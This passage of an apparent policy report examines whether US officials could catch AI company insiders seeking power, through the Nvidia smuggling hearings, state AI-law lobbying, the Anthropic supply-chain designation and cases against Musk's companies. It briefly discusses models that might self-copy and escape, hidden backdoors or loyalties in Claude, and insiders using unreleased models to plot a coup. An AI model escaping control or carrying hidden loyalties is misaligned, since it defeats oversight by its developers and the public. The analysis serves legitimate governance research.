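The government's assurances were weaker than they sounded. Attorney General Todd Blanche had told Trump that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang before he returned. Gooding's *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’* reports that when a reporter asked whether the department had ever investigated Huang, Blanche replied, "I don't understand the question."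 He also said that federal agencies had reached a "collective consensus" that the affair posed no security risk.

On 6 December, Blanche went further and said there was "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) reports. But he also said that anyone at Nvidia who turns out to have committed a crime will face charges, according to *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026).

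The lack of evidence here means somewhat more than it would if nobody had looked, because the Megaspeed investigation could have turned up messages that implicated people at Nvidia. But that investigation is still going on, so Trump's claim that Huang had been "exonerated" was premature.

### What Huang told the senators

At the Senate hearing, which lasted about three hours, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling he had long denied.

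Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. In his opening statement, quoted in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies.

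That defence depends on what Nvidia believed, and a company that asks few questions is less likely to learn facts that contradict its beliefs. US export rules partly address this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, told Huang she could not tell whether his case was "willful blindness" or "just plain incompetence".

The testimony gave investigators dates to check. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Megaspeed later refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed servers during a site visit, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In May 2025, Huang had told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about this, and he replied that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.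 That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company, although a supplier might reasonably drop a customer on suspicion alone.

It is also unclear when Huang first became suspicious. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he said he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, a year after he heard of the investigation into whether it was. He also confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. About two months later, the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, though the timing does not show that the donation led to the decision.

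The House committees learned less from their private interview with Huang. By their count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). That is about 23 times an hour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* that the chair of the House China committee called him not credible. But honest witnesses also forget things, and the committees did not offer a comparable figure from other long interviews.

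Much of what the senators asked about had already appeared in the press. Huang said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". The hearing was useful mainly because it committed him to a version of events that prosecutors, the SEC and shareholders' lawyers can now compare with Nvidia's records. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, also demanded that the company preserve every relevant document, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

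### What a committee can compel

A congressional committee has several powers over a reluctant company, but it depends on someone else to enforce most of them:

| Power | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Orders a person to testify or hand over documents | The committee's majority can usually prevent one; House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, next on 3 January 2027 |
| Testimony under oath | Lying carries up to five years in prison | Witnesses may refuse to incriminate themselves; prosecutors struggle to prove that someone did remember |
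| Criminal contempt | The full House or Senate votes to send a defiant witness's case to prosecutors; the penalty is up to a year in jail | The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute |
| Civil enforcement | The Senate asks a federal court to order compliance | Takes months; does not cover officials who refuse on the government's behalf |
| Referral | The committee passes evidence of a suspected crime to prosecutors | Prosecutors can ignore it |
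| Legislation | Congress changes the law | Needs both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber |

In practice, the Justice Department chooses which contempt of Congress cases to prosecute. It prosecuted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, for defying a September 2021 subpoena from a House committee. He went to prison in July 2024, after the committee had ceased to exist. The department declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, two other former Trump aides whom the House had voted to hold in contempt.

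The Senate can enforce a subpoena against a company without the department's help, as it did with the classified advertising site Backpage. A subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the site's chief executive in October 2015. He refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court, and in August 2016 a judge ordered him to hand over the documents.

Ten months is a long time if AI shortens the path to power. Suppose insiders need one year to take power, as in the worked example, and a committee is equally likely to learn of their plan at any point in that year. If the insiders resist the committee's subpoena for ten months, the court order arrives in time only if the committee learned of the plan in the first two months, a chance of one in six. A committee with strong evidence would not need to wait for the documents, but it would still have to persuade somebody with police powers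 to act.

The next witness, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers the export controls, may test these limits. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for him if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. If he defied it on the administration's behalf, the Senate could not use the procedure it used against Backpage, and Blanche's department would decide whether to prosecute him. Senators from both parties have shown they are willing to press the administration, and several also want to subpoena Nvidia's board.

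### Altman asks for a licence

Congress has been much slower to change the law than to hold hearings. On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw a company's licence for breaking its safety rules. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape.

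That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a plan that included licensing, but Congress did not pass it. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous.

Three and a half years after the first hearing, federal law still does not require a licence to train or use an advanced model. At Huang's hearing, Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". Altman's hearing was not about misconduct, so it is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a plot. But it does suggest that lawmakers who found a gap in the law would be unlikely to close it within a year, even with support from both parties and the industry's best-known executive.

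### From chips to models

The Nvidia case shows that Congress can act quickly on a scandal at an AI company. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Names Investigators as Lawmakers Question Huang's Contacts* (2026) reports that House committee chairs proposed a briefing by 11 November. Huang testified under oath 25 days after his apology. A credible report that an executive was plotting to seize power would presumably attract at least as much attention as an affair with a suspected spy.

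But chips are easier to trace than the use of a model. They leave shipping records, which US intelligence has used to study the network around Megaspeed, and inspectors can count them in a data centre. Exporting them to China without a licence is plainly illegal, so prosecutors know what to look for. Misuse of an unreleased model would leave little evidence outside the company's logs, and no federal law governs who inside a company may use such a model or for what.

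A committee could subpoena those logs. Destroying them to obstruct its inquiry would be a crime, but never having kept them would not. A committee could also subpoena the unredacted METR report, although members of Congress, like British MPs, have legal immunity for what they disclose in official proceedings.

Huang could plausibly say he did not know where his chips had gone, because other companies had resold them. The head of an AI developer would find it harder to claim ignorance about models running in data centres the developer controls. This may become easier as AI agents do more of the work and people review less of it, since an executive could then blame the agents.

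If an AI developer had been without its chief executive for even eleven days, that might have been enough to disrupt a plot, provided the replacement cut off the executive's access to the models and searched the logs. Nvidia's interim chief executive had no comparable way to stop smugglers who already had the chips. But an AI developer's board would have to remove the executive before the plot succeeded, and a replacement who expected the executive back within days might hesitate to search the logs.

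The worked example treats each exposure as a new chance of a response. In Nvidia's case, the administration that reassured the board had already been told about the relationship twice and had chosen not to intervene. Nvidia itself imposed the first real check on the suspected smuggling when it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, well before the scandal became public. According to Huang's testimony, the smuggling was still going on eighteen months later.

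## Capture by lobbying: the fight over US state AI laws

Congress never acted on Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, so the first American safety rules for advanced AI came from the states. Since 2024, AI companies and their investors have tried to stop these laws, weaken them or get the federal government to override them, while Anthropic has spent money to support stronger rules. The outcome affects every other kind of government scrutiny, because lawmakers decide what officials may demand from a company and how many officials there are to do so.

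### Influence without bribes

A company can steer a regulator by legal means. Officials who write AI rules need someone to explain the technology, and many of the people who understand it best work for the companies. A company can also persuade officials to worry about one risk rather than another, hire the people who wrote the rules, pay for university research or help friendly candidates win elections. Some of this is useful, since a regulator who refused to talk to engineers would write bad rules.

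Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They looked at a list of 15 routes of influence and picked out those that mattered most in AI policy:

| Route | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
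| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling lawmakers that rules would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories, or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
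| Revolving door | 6 at most | Hiring former congressional staff as lobbyists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money to candidates |

The best-known case of the revolving door is that of Cédric O, a former French official who had criticized the technology industry. He helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements of the EU's AI Act.

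The counts measure what worried the experts, not how well each route works. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also define capture more strictly than most people who use the word. They require that the industry's influence caused a result that harms the public interest, so a bad law that no company asked for does not count, and neither does a failed campaign.

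Some of the experts' answers have dated quickly. Few mentioned donations, but the industry's big political committees did not exist yet. None of them thought that companies were trying to change who regulates them, for instance by getting a weak federal law to override stronger state laws. Just over a year later, the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for a decade.

Companies might also overwhelm a regulator with technical material that only they can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. Businesses offered less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research. Trade associations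 cited legal sources over three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave some of that work to the associations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators. But they counted citations, not changes to the rules, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need for citations. They point out that the industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

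In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape the debate and ways of getting around existing law, and the usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Reporters tend to write about conspicuous cases, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture there is.

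### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than the state laws that followed it. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year.

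OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a planned state agency for advanced AI and limited the attorney general's power to sue over a model that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill.

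Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The objection was serious, and Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so the veto does not prove capture. But his objection was a reason to cover smaller models too, and SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also applies only to very large ones.

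Wiener based SB 53 largely on the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto. These are the main differences:

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None; legislators removed a plan to start them in 2030 |
| Shutting a model down | The developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
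| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cyberattacks it covers | Those that do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure | Those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |

For the cheapest models that SB 1047 covered, 10% of the training cost would have been about $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

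Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. One expert had suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies might like their existing practices written into law, which would force competitors to match them. SB 53 comes close to doing this, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the law required it. The public still gained something, because a company could previously abandon its framework without breaking any AI law, and now it risks a fine if it does not follow the one it has published.

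New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The New York law is stricter than California's in some ways. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the state will set up an office to oversee the companies.

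Opponents of these laws therefore failed to stop regulation in either state, but the laws that passed were much milder than the original proposals. It is hard to say how much lobbying contributed to this, because governors also worry about jobs and legislators trade away parts of a bill to save the rest. Anthropic's requests in 2024 are the clearest case of a company changing the text, and Anthropic was the developer most favourable to regulation.

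### Attempts to override the states

A federal law forbidding state AI laws was a simpler solution for the companies that disliked them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did Dario Amodei, who argued that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze and called for a federal transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

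Supporters tried again that autumn to pass a similar measure, this time as part of the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override such laws.

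Only Congress or a court can set aside a state law, so California could keep enforcing SB 53 after the executive order while the administration looked for ways to challenge it. The order may still have discouraged other states from passing new laws, since poorer states have more reason than California to worry about losing a grant.

### What $79 million bought

The next Congress would decide whether to override the states, so AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. They did it mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, these committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, adds that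 they spent most of it before November. There were two main networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money behind it | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit |
| Main aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
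| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend Anthropic's money on elections. That may keep the company's own money out of campaigns, but if it pays for the nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit could spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

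Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 plan of raising a huge sum and using it to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The group's main target was Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending by the two networks on his race, slightly less than the total of Stan's figures. By either count, this was more than a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on all 68 seats.

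Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After that, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive one was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers AI and cryptocurrency committees together and reports that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the day after the election.

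AI money does not explain all of the losses. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the group that wants stronger rules. But voters were clearly hostile to the industry's expansion, rejecting AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

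Leading the Future removed one of its most prominent opponents but did not get its national rulebook before the election. Public First lost its most expensive race. The state laws it presumably wants to keep have survived, but Congress has not added the stronger safeguards Public First asks for.

Counting wins may miss the main effect of lobbying, because a legislator who has watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to propose a bill, and that decision doesn't appear in the count. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' influence over Congress came from fear of their dominance. That fear should now be weaker. The industry took credit for driving Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of office in 2024 and then spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won.

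A lack of money is unlikely to limit future efforts. The $79 million is about 0.06% of the cash Anthropic reported in its prospectus. A company with that much cash could afford to keep funding campaigns through many more election losses if its insiders wanted to buy influence.

The public could follow this spending because candidates' outside supporters must report to the Federal Election Commission. That system also has gaps. Bot Mutiny cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this broke the disclosure rules.

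### When safety rules are the capture

Some opponents of regulation argue that safety rules are themselves a form of capture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing capture this way in October 2025, and again when Amodei published a plan for federal legislation in November 2026.

Amodei's plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one, so that outsiders have time to test it. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants to slow the few companies at the frontier at the point where AI speeds up its own development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis,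 the head of Google DeepMind, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown.

The economist George Stigler made the classic version of Sacks's argument in 1971, concluding that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to technology. A rule that protects big companies is worth a lot to each of them, while its cost is spread so thinly over the public that few people bother to fight it. Large companies can also afford the lawyers. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but about 0.03% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic already gives METR's evaluators access, so a law requiring such access would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has never allowed it.

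Amodei answered part of this in 2025. SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties, and he said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. The lobbying record also mostly supports him. Companies using AI rules against competitors came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and Leading the Future's donors have spent money to get that outcome.

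The waiting period would be an odd way to protect the leading developer. American rivals would also have to wait when they reached the same point, but Chinese developers would not. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December, so a single 90-day wait could erase almost the whole lead. That is a good reason for anyone who fears Chinese AI to oppose the plan, but it makes the plan look less like a scheme to enrich Anthropic.

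Sacks's charge is stronger against the power to block training. Whoever holds that power can decide which companies get to compete, and the largest companies would have the most money and expertise to influence the decision. If they used that influence to drive out rivals, they would also remove a check on their own insiders.

### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues more carefully against giving such powers to one government agency. He accepts that the leading AI companies pose unusual risks and need oversight. He also wants rules to apply to the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which would cover insiders better than most existing laws do.

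Ball objects to a single regulator because it would depend on the companies for information, and so would tend to defer to them even if everyone involved was honest. But he considers this only part of the problem, and notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. He worries more about lobbying by others, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI. An agency with power over every advanced model would give them one place to lobby for slowing AI down. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

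He proposes that the government license several private bodies to inspect AI companies. A developer that chose to join one would gain protection from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete with one another, could hire faster than a government, and might persuade companies to share secrets they would keep from an official.

Companies could pick the most lenient inspector. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but an inspector that loses income when a client leaves has a reason to avoid offending that client's executives. Arthur Andersen was also a private body that companies chose and paid. Joining would be voluntary, so executives with something to hide could stay out if they gave up the legal protection.

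### A weaker law and a blind eye

This lobbying does not show that officials would overlook a crime. A legislator who voted against mandatory audits would presumably still want the police to arrest an executive for breaking into a ministry's computers. The people who would investigate, such as federal agents and prosecutors, had little to do with SB 1047. Even the ten-year ban on state AI laws would have left in place most laws that apply to every business, including those California used to sue OpenAI in November 2026. Whether officials drop cases against companies they like is a separate question with separate evidence.

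Dickinson would add that ordinary law already covers the worst misuse, because fraud committed with AI is still illegal. Those laws do allow for punishment, but prosecutors can only use them once they know that something has happened. Special rules for AI companies are mostly about finding out earlier.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm included a model's cyberattack on critical infrastructure, whoever had ordered it. SB 53's narrower wording may leave out an attack that a chief executive directs. There is no sign that anyone asked for this change to protect executives, but an unintended gap is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit it.

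In the worked example, the insiders' chance of success is 0.28 at the fraud studies' exposure rate of 0.15 a year. If SB 1047's yearly audits had added 0.2 exposures a year, that chance would have fallen to 0.25. If corrupt officials ignored everything they learned, it would rise from 0.28 to 0.30. With these invented numbers, losing the audits helps the insiders slightly more than corrupt officials do, because so little is exposed in the first place.

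Officials also need enough staff to use the powers they have. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on chips. Smugglers of Nvidia's chips have evaded these controls. Both parties in Congress have supported the controls, yet in 2025 the bureau was short of money and used outdated computer systems. By Wei and colleagues' standard, the shortage counts as capture only if companies caused it, and Ball does not say that they did.

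California has a similar weakness. The agency that Wiener gave up in August 2024 would have specialised in advanced AI, whereas under SB 53 companies send their risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York's new office could do better if the state can recruit people who understand the summaries. Ball acknowledges that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes hired able experts despite government pay, so it is possible. But AI companies will want to hire the same people, and an official who hopes to work for one of them has a reason not to antagonise it.

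## Scrutiny that depends on political favour: Anthropic and Elon Musk's companies

Selective enforcement means applying the law to some companies and sparing others for reasons other than their conduct. If American officials do this, insiders could avoid scrutiny by staying on good terms with the president.

Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction, and in early 2026 the Trump administration moved to cut off all government business with it. By contrast, Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election and took a post in the administration while federal agencies were investigating his companies.

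### An ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

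That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

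Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. It was the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

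Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that every ruler has depended on soldiers and officials. The two uses that Anthropic refused are close to what a government would need to replace them. That does not show that anyone in this administration planned this, and the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses.

### The government's reasons

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, which he said belonged to elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives". This is a serious concern about AI company insiders, because an executive who can decide what an army may do has power that nobody voted for. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government. He argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for the military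 if it keeps control over lawful uses.

The security case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

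The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product was weak. The company cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and it cannot see what users ask. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. By April, according to news reports the court cites, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

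Michael's worry about hidden behaviour was still reasonable. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that outside auditors might never detect a hidden loyalty. But the same worry applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts:

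| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military purchasing, known as Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
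| Why the government acted | Largely to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Acceptable, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
| Result | Struck down the designation and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order | Upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, 2 to 1 |

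Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The courts disagreed about motive, which determines whether the case counts as selective enforcement. A customer may stop buying from a supplier because it refused a contract term, which is conduct, but the First Amendment protects criticism of the government, which is speech.

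Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, had the stronger evidence on this point. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The limits had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a danger. Government lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon would have feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, so the refusal cannot be the whole explanation. The appeals court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement on national security.

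The judges' positions only partly followed the party of the president who appointed them. Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court's majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed the dissenter, Karen Henderson. She thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate subversion through deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

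The appeals ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but other agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

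### What the punishment did

The government punished Anthropic much faster than most watchdogs investigate a company. Trump acted one day after Amodei's statement. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude. Lin first blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's post. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

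Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It could afford that loss, and the dispute did not deter investors from buying its shares in November. A smaller developer might have had to give in. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could expose it to political backlash.

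The SEC had also told staff to remove Claude after Trump's order. It still cleared Anthropic's prospectus, and there is no sign that the feud delayed the share sale. The agency seems to have done its routine work as usual, even for a company the president had attacked.

The measures may have weakened other scrutiny. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures threatened open debate among the people who best understand how AI could lead to "catastrophic misuse". Outsiders depend on such people for much of what they know about unreleased models. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling could let the government coerce its suppliers. Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic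 will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon was not checking whether Anthropic's executives misused the company's models. A company that agreed to allow "all lawful uses" of its models would have avoided the confrontation even if its chief executive had been using an unreleased model to plan a coup.

### What became of the cases against Musk's companies

When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, Musk and his companies faced at least 65 actual or potential actions by 11 federal agencies. This count comes from *Calculating Risk* (2025), a memo by the Minority Staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations about what Musk might avoid paying now that he had a government role. The staff could estimate amounts for only 40 of the matters, totalling at least $2.37 billion. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff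 and spending across the government, including at agencies that regulated his companies. The administration told a court that he was only an adviser with no formal power to make decisions.

The minority staff, who worked for the committee's Democrats, estimated what Musk's companies might have had to pay if everything had gone against them. About half of the total, $1.19 billion, is for allegedly misleading statements about Tesla's self-driving features. Another $281 million is for statements about the risks of products from Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company. The memo's fines for SpaceX's rocket launches and for workplace safety at three companies come to about $1.3 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. The total leaves out 25 matters that the staff could not price, including several investigations of Tesla crashes.

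Agencies often close investigations without announcing it, so outsiders cannot follow all of these matters. Four of the better-known ones went in different directions:

| Matter | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| A 2023 Justice Department case accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum | The department dropped it in February 2025 |
| A 2024 labour board case over SpaceX's dismissal of eight employees who had criticised Musk | An appeals court blocked it in August 2025, and the board dropped it in February 2026 |
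| An SEC lawsuit, filed six days before Trump took office, over Musk's late disclosure of his Twitter shares | The SEC kept it going and opposed Musk's request to dismiss it |
| Road safety investigations of Tesla's driver assistance software | The safety agency opened another in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars |
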